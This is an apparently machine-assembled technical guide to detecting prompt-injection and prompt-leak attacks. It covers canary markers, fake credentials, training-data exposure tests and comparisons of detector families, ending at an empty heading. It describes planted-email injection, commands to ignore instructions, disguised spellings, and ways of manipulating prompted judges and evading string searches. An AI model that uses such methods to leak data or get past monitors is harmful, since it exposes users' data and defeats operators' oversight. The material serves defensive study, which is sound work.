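Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, tested how often such a marker leaks along with the instructions. They built a document-chat application on GPT-3.5 Turbo that could list and read stored files, then attacked it with requests for its hidden instructions. The attacks fell into 11 classes, each using one of five techniques or a combination of them. For each class, the researchers kept 1,000 attacks that had leaked the instructions. They added 1,000 ordinary prompts to measure false alarms.

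The two canary checks came from Vigil and Rebuff, open-source tools for detecting prompt injection. By default, each puts a marker enclosed in special characters before the hidden instructions and searches the reply for that marker. Vigil's marker had 16 characters and Rebuff's had eight. Since all 11,000 attacks had leaked the instructions, a perfect check would have caught nearly all of them. Vigil's caught none, and Rebuff's caught at most about 1% in any class.

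Placing the marker between two sentences of the instructions made no difference for Vigil and little for Rebuff. Gakh and Bahsi then added a line to Rebuff's version of the instructions, telling the model that the marker was a secret to be included only when somebody asked for the instructions. The table shows how the results changed.

| Attack class | Rebuff's default check | With the added line |
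|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0% | 41% |
| Disguised spelling | 0% | 42% |
| Long run of repeated characters | 0% | 71% |
| Demand that the reply open with agreement | 1% | 71% |
| Command to ignore earlier instructions | 0% | 72% |
| Agreement, ignore, spelling | 1% | 77% |
| Agreement, ignore, spelling, repetition | 1% | 79% |
| Ignore, spelling | 0% | 80% |
| Ignore, repetition | 0% | 81% |
| Ignore, spelling, repetition | 0% | 84% |
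| Agreement, ignore | 1% | 94% |

With the added line, the check caught 72% of leaks on average, so it still missed about 3,100 of the 11,000. It flagged at most 1.6% of the ordinary prompts, because a combination of detectors that flagged every prompt this check did flagged only 1.6% of them.

Gakh and Bahsi think the default checks failed because the model did not treat the marker as part of its instructions. When an attacker asked for the instructions, the model repeated them without the marker. The characters around Vigil's marker also resemble those that mark comments in code, which the model may have learned to skip. This explanation fits the results, but it rests on manual prompting rather than a controlled comparison of different enclosing characters.

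The added line also makes the check depend on whether the model recognizes a request for its instructions and includes the marker. The check can therefore raise an alert when the model has not revealed its instructions, and it can miss a leak when the question did not look like a request for them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was already old in 2025, and the same attacks worked much less often on newer models. About 2% of the attacks extracted the instructions from GPT-4o and 19% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those reruns measured only leaks, so they do not show how often a newer model would include the canary marker. It might follow the added line more reliably, or it might withhold the "secret" marker while paraphrasing everything else.

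Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a current model, but later studies test related questions. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) worked mainly with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A plain search for canaries in the output caught 30% of single-message attacks, with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. The 30% is a share of all attack prompts, including any that leaked nothing for the search to find, so it is not comparable with the 41% to 94% above. When the attacker drew a secret out in pieces over 20 turns, a canary check caught only three of 50 synthetic conversations (6%).

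*The Framing Gap* (2026) found in tests on GPT-4o that a plain string match missed encoded copies of a planted token. Decoding the output first helped only with encodings the defenders had anticipated. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6, refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number. Statistical decoders still found traces of the number in the models' other outputs that no string search would have caught.

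### Testing for leaks that do not repeat the text

Jiang, Jin and He (2024), in *PromptKeeper*, replace the string search with a hypothesis test. It asks whether a reply looks more like one written with the hidden instructions or one written without them. The test statistic is the reply's mean log-likelihood:

M = the average, over the reply's tokens, of log Pr(token | instructions, query, earlier tokens).

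M is higher when the instructions make the reply easier to predict. A French translation of the instructions may share almost no words with the English original, but a model given the original can predict the translation quite well.

Before going live, the operator runs a set of ordinary queries with and without the instructions and records the distribution of M for each group. This gives two probability densities, g_with and g_without. For each new reply, PromptKeeper computes the ratio

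Λ = g_with(M) / g_without(M).

The test assumes that a reply leaks unless Λ is below a cutoff. The operator sets the cutoff so that the test misses a leaking reply with probability α, which was 5% in the main experiments.

Suppose M averages −0.6 with the instructions and −1.4 without them, and both distributions are normal with a standard deviation of 0.25. The 5% cutoff is then −0.6 − 1.645 × 0.25 = −1.01. PromptKeeper clears a reply that scores −1.3 and rejects one that scores −0.7. It also rejects about 6% of the replies that the instructions did not influence.

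After rejecting a reply, PromptKeeper writes another using dummy instructions of similar length, because a refusal would reveal information. Jiang and colleagues show this with an email assistant whose instructions set a 100-word limit. They asked it to repeat sentences that stated various limits. A version that blocked detected leaks gave an empty reply only when the stated limit was near 100, which revealed the number.

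Models can create the same problem without any filter. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) reports that MiMo-V2.6-Pro often refused to repeat a list of short strings if one was a fragment of its secret, but complied if none was. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.8 Flash did not. An attacker could learn about a secret from such refusals even though no reply contained it.

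The table gives PromptKeeper's results on 79 real sets of instructions from OpenAI's GPT Store. The score, token F1, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many words the attacker's text shares with the true instructions. The attacker either asked for the instructions or reconstructed them from replies to ordinary questions, such as what the assistant can do.

| Defence | Llama-3.1 8B, asked directly | Mistral 7B, asked directly | Llama-3.1 8B, ordinary questions | Mistral 7B, ordinary questions |
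|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3 | 59.2 | 33.6 | 37.2 |
| Telling the model to keep the text secret | 55.6 | 56.6 | 31.5 | 34.3 |
| Rejecting replies similar in meaning to the instructions | 25.7 | 30.9 | 31.2 | 33.8 |
| PromptKeeper | 13.2 | 16.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| Model never receives the instructions | 12.6 | 16.2 | 22.0 | 21.5 |

The last row shows how well an attacker does when there is nothing to leak. PromptKeeper brought the attacker's score to within a point of that baseline on both models when the attacker used direct requests. It removed about 78% of the attacker's advantage on Llama and 60% on Mistral when the attacker used ordinary questions, so some information still leaked.

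PromptKeeper treats any dependence on the hidden text as a leak, although the shop wants its assistant's answers to depend on the refund policy. Raising α lets more replies through, which helped the models follow their instructions but protected the hidden text slightly less. PromptKeeper also needs the probability of every token, which many providers of rented models do not supply, and new reference distributions whenever the hidden text changes. Both requirements would be obstacles for the shop. The experiments used only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

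A team that can't see a model's token probabilities can combine simpler checks. *AgentLeak* (2026) searches first for canaries, then for known formats such as card numbers, and finally uses a judge model to look for paraphrased disclosures. On a labelled English sample, the judge missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean outputs.

### Markers for users and documents

The shop needs a different marker for each customer to detect leaks between them. *Canary Token Injection*, a guide to an experimental monitoring tool, describes the usual setup. The tool adds a short token to the context of a user's request, records who owns it, and searches every response for tokens that belong to someone else. It rates a match between two users as critical and a match between two sessions of one user as medium. A very old token gets its own alert because the model's provider may have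 memorised it. The tool still delivers the response in each case.

A match shows that text crossed a boundary, but not how. One possible route is a worker process that still holds text from an earlier session, according to *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026). Another is a document search that draws on a pool shared by all users. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments with synthetic users in which separate stores, an ownership filter, or an ownership check on the retrieved text could each block the second route.

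Some matches are harmless. When a staff member asks the shop's assistant to deal with a morning's complaints, the reply may properly mention several customers. The shop should therefore search the messages that go to customers, which should not contain another customer's marker.

In a test, the team can control who is allowed to see the marker. *AgentSecBench* (2026) puts the marker in a client's data, which the current user is not allowed to access, and leaves it out of an otherwise identical control run. If the marker appears only in the first run, the application has broken its access rules, and memorised training data cannot be the reason.

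*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) points out that current benchmarks reset the context between tasks, so they miss leaks from one session to the next. The shop's regression suite also clears the assistant's memory between cases, so it needs a few cases in which one customer's session follows another's without a reset.

A live system misses leaks when the request wasn't marked or the marker was lost. *Canary Token Injection* suggests marking 10% of requests in production, and describes a system as healthy if more than half the markers reappear in their own user's responses. If markers also survived in half of all leaks between users, the system would catch about 5% of those leaks. The survival rate may be lower, since the guide also says that models typically ignore the tokens.

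Markers in documents can disappear before they reach the model. In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), simple web-page cleaning kept almost all of the best-performing visible markers. When a language model extracted the text, each of those markers survived more than 60% of the time. If the shop summarises documents before storing them, it should check that the summaries still contain the markers.

### Fake credentials

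A fake credential can reveal a leak without anyone searching the assistant's output, because the service it appears to open raises an alarm when someone tries it. Encoding the credential does not help the attacker, who has to decode it before trying it. However, the service raises no alarm if the attacker never uses the credential.

Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes a case from ordinary software security. In April 2025 an intruder exploited an automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub and copied secrets from the company's repositories, including some fake keys for Amazon's cloud service. The intruder ran a program to test which keys worked, and the first use of a fake one alerted the security team, which says it contained the intrusion within minutes. Grafana Labs had set some fake keys for the whole organisation and others for single repositories, so the alert also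 showed where the intruder had got in.

The case shows that the technique can work, but not how often intruders avoid the tokens. An alert also doesn't always mean an attack, since several of the company's own employees set off tokens while looking around. In *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions*, Zeltser writes that alerts for fake Amazon keys from a popular free service take 2 to 30 minutes to arrive. He adds that fake web links cause the most false alarms, because people click on them and automated tools fetch them.

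If real credentials are also within the model's reach, the number of decoys matters. Chauhan and Revankar consider an attacker who extracts one credential at random from m real ones and k decoys, and a search of the output that misses a leaked decoy with probability β. The probability of detection is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β).

With two real keys, three decoys and β = 1%, the chance of detecting a leak is 59%. Eighteen decoys would raise it to 89%. Keeping the real keys in the code that runs the tools, where the model cannot see them, is better because m is then zero and every key that leaks is a decoy.

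The formula assumes that the attacker cannot tell decoys from real secrets. *PHANTOM* (2026) argues that decoys made from a template are often recognizable, because a generic username and a default server region do not match the company's naming conventions. A useful decoy at the shop would follow the shop's naming conventions and sit among similar files.

A tool can also serve as a decoy. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that offers the model five tools with tempting names and no legitimate use. A call to one of them could result from indirect injection, but also from a confused model picking the wrong tool or a user typing an attack directly, so the paper goes too far in treating any call as certain proof of indirect injection. Still, a call is much stronger evidence than the detector's other trigger, a mere mention of a decoy's name in incoming text.

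### Markers in training data

If the shop fine-tunes a model on old support conversations, the model may memorise customers' details and repeat them to strangers. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *The Secret Sharer*. The team inserts invented secrets into the training data, trains the model as usual, and then measures how much more probability the model assigns to those secrets than to equally plausible ones that were not in the data.

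To measure the preference, the team lists every possible value of the secret and ranks them by the probability that the model assigns. Then

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary).

A four-digit code has 10,000 candidates. If the inserted code ranks first, its exposure is 13.3, the maximum. At rank 10 it is 10.0, at rank 5,000 it is 1, and at rank 10,000 it is 0. Each extra point halves the number of guesses an attacker who tries the most likely codes first would need.

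Some canaries get high exposure scores by chance. A canary that the model was not trained on has a probability of about 2⁻ˣ of reaching an exposure of x, so about one in 64 such canaries would reach 6. The team therefore needs a control group of canaries that it left out of the training data.

Carlini and colleagues added a canary, a sentence containing a random nine-digit number, to a small collection of financial news. The model they trained on it ranked that number first among a billion candidates, giving the canary an exposure of about 30. But when the model completed the sentence by itself, its most likely first digit was 0, while the canary's number began with 2. A high exposure therefore shows that a determined attacker could extract the secret, but it doesn't show that ordinary users will come across it.

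Researchers also tested Smart Compose, Google's system for completing sentences in email. A canary that appeared 10,000 times among roughly a billion training sequences reached an exposure of only 10, and very rare canaries showed no sign of memorisation. Google could use such results to limit how much the model learned from any small group of users.

A low exposure reading is less reliable the less the canary resembles the real data. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained GPT-OSS-20B to classify bank customers' messages and repeat a four-digit code in its answer. When the message contained the code, the model learned to copy it, and median exposure was still below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances. When the code was blanked out of the training message, the model could produce it only from memory, and exposure reached the maximum by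 16 appearances.

The shop's training examples could fall into either group. If a customer quotes an order number and the reply repeats it, the model has little to memorise. A delivery address that the assistant looked up is riskier if the training example includes the reply but not the database result. Canaries that the reply repeats from the customer's message would not measure this second risk.

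A canary's exposure also depends on when it appears in training and which other canaries are present. For codes that appeared eight times, Schwarzschild and colleagues measured a median exposure of 3.7 if they came early in training and 13.3 if they came late. When the learning rate fell during training, the early codes had the higher median, 8.8 against 1.3. On a model that reads screenshots, adding canaries that were repeated more often raised the median for codes that appeared twice from 10.0 to the maximum of 14.3. The shop should therefore test with the training schedule it will use for the real model.

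Benchmark authors also use training canaries to find out whether a model was trained on the test questions. *AgentFairBench* (2026) published a 28-character token in its public files and attached the same token to its private questions. A model that reproduces the token may have been trained on the public files, which is ordinary contamination. If the model's developers never had access to those files, the private questions have probably leaked. Separate tokens for the public files and private questions would distinguish the two cases more reliably.

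*AgentFairBench* also accepts near matches, with up to about four characters changed, because models sometimes make copying errors. But 22 of the canary's 28 characters are a fixed label, and only six look random. A model that reproduced the label and filled in the other six characters at random would produce a near match at least 5% of the time, so a search that accepts near matches needs a canary with a longer random part.

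### Canaries in the regression suite

A canary gives a regression test a simple pass-or-fail check. The harness generates a new 16-character marker for each run, which ties any match to that run. It places the marker in the hidden instructions or in a second customer's order record, then delivers the stored attack. A fixed marker would be less reliable because it could come from an old log or the assistant's memory, and a developer could make the test pass by filtering that one string.

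The search has to cover everything that leaves the application. Chauhan and Revankar describe tool-call arguments as a severe blind spot in their prototype and recommend checking them before the call goes out. At the shop, the harness should search each reply, the recipient, subject and body of each message, and the address of each shareable link. It can also decode common formats before searching, though this does not guarantee full coverage.

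The team then has to test the alarm, because a lack of alerts could mean either that the application is secure or that the alarm is broken. After every deployment, a test script deliberately sends a marker through each channel, and somebody confirms that the alert reaches the person on duty. Grafana Labs recommends triggering a few tokens this way and using the exercise to write instructions for responders.

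This proves only that the search recognises a marker that gets out, not that a leaking model will include the marker, which is where the default checks in Vigil and Rebuff failed. To measure that, the shop can collect replies in which a human reader has confirmed a leak of the instructions and count how many contain the marker. If 72% do, the chance that three independent leaks would all pass unnoticed is about 2%. If 41% do, it is 21%. If the marker never comes out with the instructions, the alarm will miss every leak. A lack of alarms therefore does not prove that nothing leaked, and the team should keep reading a sample of transcripts by hand.

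The shop should regularly replace the markers in its live system. It should also change a marker whenever it fires, or when somebody pastes it into a support ticket or shared document, since later matches could come from that copy. Grafana Labs archives a token that has fired because an intruder might reuse or sell it. The shop should keep searching for retired markers, because one that reappears may come from a memory store that somebody forgot to clear. If each marker has 16 characters, even a long list of old ones adds almost no accidental matches.

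## From findings to detection rules: what comparative tests of detectors show

Strangers keep writing to the assistant between regression tests, so the shop needs a detection rule to warn it when one of them tries the planted-email attack again or finds a way around the repair. The finding contains most of what the team needs to write that rule.

### From the planted email to a working rule

The team first lists the traces the attack left in the logs. For each one, it considers how easily an attacker could reach the same goal without leaving that trace.

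| Where | Trace | How an attacker could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | The wording of the planted instruction | Reword, translate or disguise it |
| Text the assistant read | A stranger's email came before the order lookup | Hard to avoid, but every genuine complaint leaves the same trace |
| Tool calls | An order lookup, then an outgoing message | Use another tool, such as the one that creates links |
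| Destination | An address missing from the customer's record | Get an address into the record first |

The destination is the best basis for a rule. Rewording an email takes seconds, but the stolen data still has to arrive somewhere the attacker can read it. In plain pseudocode, the rule might be:

```
before the assistant sends a message or creates a link:
    if the content includes a customer's order data
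    and the recipient was not in that customer's record yesterday
    and the assistant has read text from outside the shop:
        hold the action and raise an alert
```

The rule uses "yesterday" so that an attacker cannot add an address and use it minutes later. A shareable link has no fixed recipient, so the rule treats it as going to a stranger.

The condition about order data is the hardest to program. A simple version searches the outgoing text for order numbers and addresses that the lookups returned, but it would miss encoded or paraphrased copies. A stricter version assumes that any message sent after a lookup contains the data of every customer looked up so far. This works only if each complaint has its own session. If the assistant handled many complaints in one session, nearly every message would appear to contain another customer's data.

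The condition about outside text prevents alerts when a staff member asks the assistant to send an order to a courier. It has to cover text held in memory from earlier sessions, or the rule would miss an instruction that an attacker plants on Monday and that takes effect on Tuesday.

Next, the team tests the rule on stored attacks. It switches off the recipient check in the test copy so that the attacks reach the tool call, and confirms that the rule fires every time. Then it runs the rule over a month of ordinary traffic. Suppose the assistant sent 12,000 messages and the rule flagged 36, nearly all of them invoices for accountants or deliveries to friends. That is about one alert a day, which a person can check. Exempting a large mail provider's domain would remove most of these alerts, but an attacker can open an account there too. Letting customers add a confirmed address to their record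 would be safer.

The rule also needs a severity, an owner and an expiry date. An alert about an attempt that the recipient check blocked might wait until morning, but an alert about a message that got out should wake somebody up. The owner decides on changes to the rule and hears about new tools that can send data. At expiry, perhaps after six months, the owner repeats both tests and renews or retires the rule. Otherwise the shop will accumulate rules that nobody understands, including some that stopped working when a developer renamed a field in the log.

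A rule on wording, by contrast, might raise an alert when an incoming email mentions an order history and asks the reader to forward it. This rule can fire before the assistant reads the email, and it records attempts that fail. But it misses the same request in French, and it flags a customer who wants her order history sent to her accountant. The rule on actions works the same way in any language, but it only detects attacks that leave a trace in a tool call. If a planted email makes the assistant give staff a false summary of a complaint, there is no suspicious action to detect, so detectors that examine text are still useful to the shop.

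### Detector families and how they compare

Four families of detector examine text. Word patterns search for known phrases, and developers often write them in YARA, a format that malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. Similarity search converts a text into an embedding and raises an alarm if the embedding is close enough to that of a stored attack. A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be an attack. A prompted judge is a general-purpose model instructed to rate the text. Rules on actions, such as the shop's, form a separate family because they examine what the application is about to do.

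Gakh and Bahsi compared the four text-based families on the same prompt-leak attacks and ordinary prompts they had used to test canaries. Besides Vigil and Rebuff, they tested LLM Guard, an open-source product that relies on a trained classifier.

| Family | Version tested | Attacks caught (recall) | Ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word patterns | Vigil's YARA rules | 24.8% | 0% |
| Word patterns | Rebuff's heuristics | 33% | 0% |
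| Similarity to stored attacks | Vigil | 85.9% | 1.0% |
| Similarity to stored attacks | Rebuff | 87.5% | 0.7% |
| Trained classifier | LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% |
| Trained classifier | Vigil, recommended threshold | 98.6% | 5.0% |
| Trained classifier | Vigil, stricter threshold | 96.8% | 1.4% |
| Prompted judge | Rebuff with GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.4% | 49.9% |
| Prompted judge | Rebuff with GPT-4o | 86.8% | 2.1% |

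The word patterns were meant only to catch commands to ignore earlier instructions, and they missed even those when they used a synonym that wasn't on the patterns' lists.

LLM Guard and Vigil run the same classifier, made by the security company Protect AI. LLM Guard raises an alarm at a score of 0.92, while Vigil's two settings in the table are 0.98 and 0.999. Raising Vigil's threshold cut false alarms from 5.0% to 1.4% and lowered recall by less than two percentage points. Differences between products at their default settings may therefore reflect their thresholds more than their detectors.

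A prompted judge is also vulnerable because it reads the attacker's text and can follow instructions in it. Gakh and Bahsi wrote attacks that made Rebuff's judge score them as harmless and still worked on the application behind it. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o did not prevent this. They trace the problem to how Rebuff inserted untrusted text into the judge's prompt.

The results depend on how each product combines its detectors. Vigil raises an alarm if its YARA rules match, or if both its classifier and its similarity search flag the prompt. Overall, it caught 83.8% of attacks and flagged none of the 1,000 ordinary prompts. Gakh and Bahsi criticise Vigil for requiring the classifier and the similarity search to agree, because a new kind of attack that the classifier recognises will have no close match in the similarity search's store. They are right about new attacks, but the requirement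 also eliminated the classifier's false alarms.

These tests favour the detectors somewhat, since the researchers chose the similarity and judge thresholds using the same prompts on which they reported the results. All the attacks were direct requests for hidden instructions, so the tests don't show how well the detectors catch attacks delivered through planted emails. Vigil and Rebuff also appear to be abandoned. The figures are more useful for understanding the families of detectors than for choosing a product.

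### How far a stored attack generalises

Storing a finding in a similarity database is the quickest way to turn it into a detector, because nobody has to write a pattern or train a model. To measure the effect, Gakh and Bahsi added attacks that replaced letters with similar-looking symbols to Rebuff's database, then retested every class of attack.

| Attack class | Caught with the original store | Caught with disguised examples added |
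|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Ignore, spelling | 94.0% | 100% |
| Ignore, spelling, repetition | 85.3% | 100% |
| Agreement, ignore, spelling | 78.8% | 100% |
| Agreement, ignore, spelling, repetition | 71.8% | 100% |
| Long run of repeated characters | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Plain request | 91.4% | 92.7% |

The new examples helped with every class that used disguised spelling, including those that combined it with other tricks. They helped very little against repeated characters used alone. False alarms did not increase.

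All the attacks in the table sought the same hidden instructions, so the results suggest that a stored attack helps detect more than its exact wording but far from every attack with the same goal. The store may not even catch disguised spelling in general, because Gakh and Bahsi used one fixed substitute for each letter, which made all the disguised attacks look alike to the embedding model. An attacker who used different symbols might evade detection more often.

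If the shop stores the planted email, its detector will probably catch close rewordings, but it may miss the same request in another language or inside a product review. The team can use the fuzzer to measure this with little effort. They store half of the successful variants from one family, test the detector on the other half, and then test it on variants from a different family.

### False alarms at real traffic levels

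Ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks in most applications, which makes a modest false positive rate expensive. If a is the share of requests that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

a × recall / [a × recall + (1 − a) × false positive rate].

Suppose an application receives 100,000 requests a day, and 10 of them are attacks. The table shows what the formula gives for Gakh and Bahsi's results, both for whole products and for their own combination of detectors from Vigil and Rebuff.

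| Product | Recall | False positive rate | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Real alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 99.9% | 12.7% | 10 | 12,700 | 1 in 1,270 |
| Rebuff, with the improved canary check | 98.1% | 3.4% | 9.8 | 3,400 | 1 in 350 |
| Combination | 98.1% | 1.6% | 9.8 | 1,600 | 1 in 160 |
| Vigil | 83.8% | 0 in 1,000 | 8.4 | 0 to 300 | At least 1 in 37 |

Vigil's range comes from the 95% upper bound on its false positive rate, about 0.3% for 1,000 clean prompts. Even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about 0.01% for half of its alarms to be real. Confirming that rate takes roughly 30,000 ordinary requests without a false alarm, far more than most comparisons use.

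The F1 score, which many detector papers report, can hide a high false-positive rate. Gakh and Bahsi's data had 11 attacks for every ordinary prompt, so a detector that flagged everything would score 95.6%, although it would make the application unusable.

The same calculation applies to rules on actions, but these rules check fewer events. If one request in 50 leads to an outgoing message, the same application sends 2,000 messages a day. A false positive rate of 0.3%, like that of the shop's rule, would produce six false alarms a day. A noisy text detector can still help rank those alerts. An alert about an unfamiliar recipient deserves faster attention if the classifier also flagged the email the assistant had just read.

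### Detectors on the text that agents read

An assistant with tools reads database records, confirmations and calendar entries as well as messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two prompted judges on such text. Liu collected harmless examples by running the correct tool calls for each benchmark task without a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the environment, repeated the calls, and used the outputs that changed as malicious examples, since they had to contain planted text.

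The tests used AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA. τ-bench simulates customer service at a retailer and an airline, and Liu put the attacks in product names, which an outside seller on a marketplace could plausibly write. BIPIA consists of emails, tables and programming answers with planted instructions. The table gives results for seven of the detectors. The first two columns of figures use the default thresholds, and the other three use thresholds that produce a 1% false positive rate on the test set in question.

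| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo outputs flagged | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
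| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

ProtectAI v2, the classifier inside LLM Guard and Vigil, caught nearly all of Gakh and Bahsi's direct attacks. But here, with its threshold set to keep false alarms at 1%, it missed almost every instruction planted in AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it would have stopped more than two-thirds of harmless tasks. Tasks average about 3.5 tool outputs, and a false alarm on any one of them blocks the task.

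Some of these false alarms have no obvious connection to attacks. For example, PIGuard gave the highest possible score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. The format of the text seems to cause some of the false alarms. Removing the field names from AgentDojo's records reduced PIGuard's false positive rate from 20.0% to 6.7%, while its recall barely changed. Even then, it caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate.

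A detector's rank for catching attacks on one benchmark did not predict its rank on another well. False alarm rates were more consistent, and detectors that flagged many harmless outputs in AgentDojo tended to do so in τ-bench as well. The shop can measure its false alarm rate on its own tool outputs before any attack occurs.

Training data explains some of the variation. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA examples, although not on the attack texts that Liu used for the main test. They had also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of τ-bench outputs containing one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of outputs containing one of the other nine. The comparison is rough because nine attacks is a small sample, but there is no sign that training on an attack's text helped PIGuard detect it.

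Horizon-Labs' developers, by contrast, trained their detector on documents and tool results with planted instructions. Liu found no copies of the test attacks in that data, yet the detector did best on both agent benchmarks. When the shop adds its finding to a training set, it should therefore include the whole email and the tool result as the assistant received them, not only the malicious sentence.

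The two judges, which were given the user's request, caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors caught. Each check also required running a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. All the detection figures are probably optimistic, because Liu set each threshold on the test data and used fixed rather than adaptive attacks.

Detectors are especially prone to flagging harmless text about security. Shire and Kim (2026) collected harmless security-related prompts from public sources for *PIDS-Bench*. A detector with an F1 score above 98% on ordinary test data flagged about a third of them. The researchers then tried every threshold on three detectors they had trained themselves. None could keep its F1 score at 95% or more while flagging no more than 10% of these prompts, and the best still flagged about 23% of them.

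Adding harmless examples that resembled attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples that the researchers had prepared, but left most of the false alarms on prompts from public sources. The set deliberately concentrates difficult cases, so the false-alarm rate of a third is not an estimate for normal traffic. Still, the results show why a shop that sells security software should test detectors on its own customers' questions, for which harmless examples written by the testing team are a poor substitute.

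### Adapting a detector from a few examples

A new finding provides one successful attack, perhaps with some variants. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) studied how much protection so few examples can provide. They showed the defender one or a few successful attacks from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations per strategy, keeping the style of the original attack but asking for different harmful content. The researchers call this step "jailbreak proliferation".

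Peng and colleagues used these examples to update the defence in five ways:

- A language model wrote word patterns and revised them until they caught the examples without flagging known harmless prompts.
- A simple classifier learned to separate attacks from harmless prompts by their embeddings.
- An existing classifier, Llama Guard 2, received the five most similar attacks as examples each time it checked a prompt.
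- The researchers trained Llama Guard 2 further on the attacks and harmless prompts.
- A language model wrote text to add to each user's prompt, designed to neutralise the attack.

Further training worked best. With one example of each strategy, it reduced the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average. Against unseen variants of those strategies, such as a different code or fictional setting, the reduction was 93.6%. Word patterns cut the success rate of the original strategies more than fifteenfold after one example, but they lost much more of their effect against the variants. Writing more imitations improved the trained detector far more than using a more capable model to write them.

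This result is more encouraging than Gakh and Bahsi's similarity results, since a detector trained on many imitations generalised well beyond the examples it started from. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get around the updated detector. The experiment also assumes the defender can recognise a successful attack afterwards, and it covers jailbreaks of 2024 models, not instructions planted in email. The shop can already generate imitations with its fuzzer, and it can set some aside to test the updated detector.

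A detector also loses accuracy if nobody updates it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, all dated between February and December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on new prompts, using its own verdicts as labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, about as good as retraining with human labels. That false positive rate would mean around 100 false alarms a day in the example with 100,000 daily requests. Self-labelling worked because most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones. A completely new type would get the wrong label, and retraining on that label would teach the detector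 to keep missing it.

The researchers built a separate monitor to find such attacks. It removes the harmful request from a suspicious prompt, attaches the remaining text to other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor did worse than the retrained detector, missing 4.1% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, but it recognised some new types that the detector did not. The data included no deliberate attempts to evade either system, and the study excluded attacks spread over several messages.

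Several systems from 2026 automate parts of this process. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), for example, checks both the prompt and the response. If it misses an attack in the prompt but catches it in the response, it saves the prompt as a candidate for its database of known attacks. A similar loop would suit the shop, because whenever the rule on actions fires, the email the assistant had just read is a good candidate for the text detectors.

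*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a 1.7-billion-parameter detector that went through six rounds of updates in a live service. Each round starts from a confirmed failure, and the current detector helps filter the training material for the next version. Starting from a confirmed failure reduces the risk that the detector repeats its own mistakes, although the filtering still depends on the current detector's classifications. *LiSA* (2026) organises occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a fixed detector, without retraining it, which may suit a small team with few findings.

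Retraining a detector on a new threat can also reduce its accuracy on older ones, according to *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026). The paper proposes training a separate detector for each new threat, leaving the others unchanged, and using a router to select which one examines each input. The router adds another possible source of error. Whichever design the shop uses, it should test an updated detector on every stored attack and on ordinary traffic, not just on the new finding.

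### Findings as a guide to suspicious actions

The studies above adapt detectors that examine text, but findings can also improve checks on actions. Zhu and Yang built a monitor, TrajGuard, from the attacks their generator discovered. They saved runs in which an attack made substantial progress towards its goal, along with the sequence of tool calls, and gave summaries of these runs to a judge model. The judge assigns a risk score between 0 and 1 to every proposed tool call before it happens and to every tool result before the agent reads it. TrajGuard stops the run if a score reaches 0.75.

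On AgentDojo, TrajGuard reduced the success rate of the generator's attacks from 41.8% to 0.0%. The agent completed 52.7% of ordinary tasks with the monitor and 54.0% without it. A conventional text detector cut attack success to 6.4%, but the agent then completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks. TrajGuard also stopped nearly all attacks from two other generators and a set of fixed templates, so it worked against methods other than the one that had supplied its examples.

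The attack generator in the experiment could not learn from the monitor's decisions. TrajGuard also depends on a prompted judge that reads untrusted text, an arrangement that Gakh and Bahsi successfully attacked in Rebuff. The shop could use such a judge for actions that are hard to define in advance and keep the recipient rule in ordinary code.

### Logs, privacy and published rules

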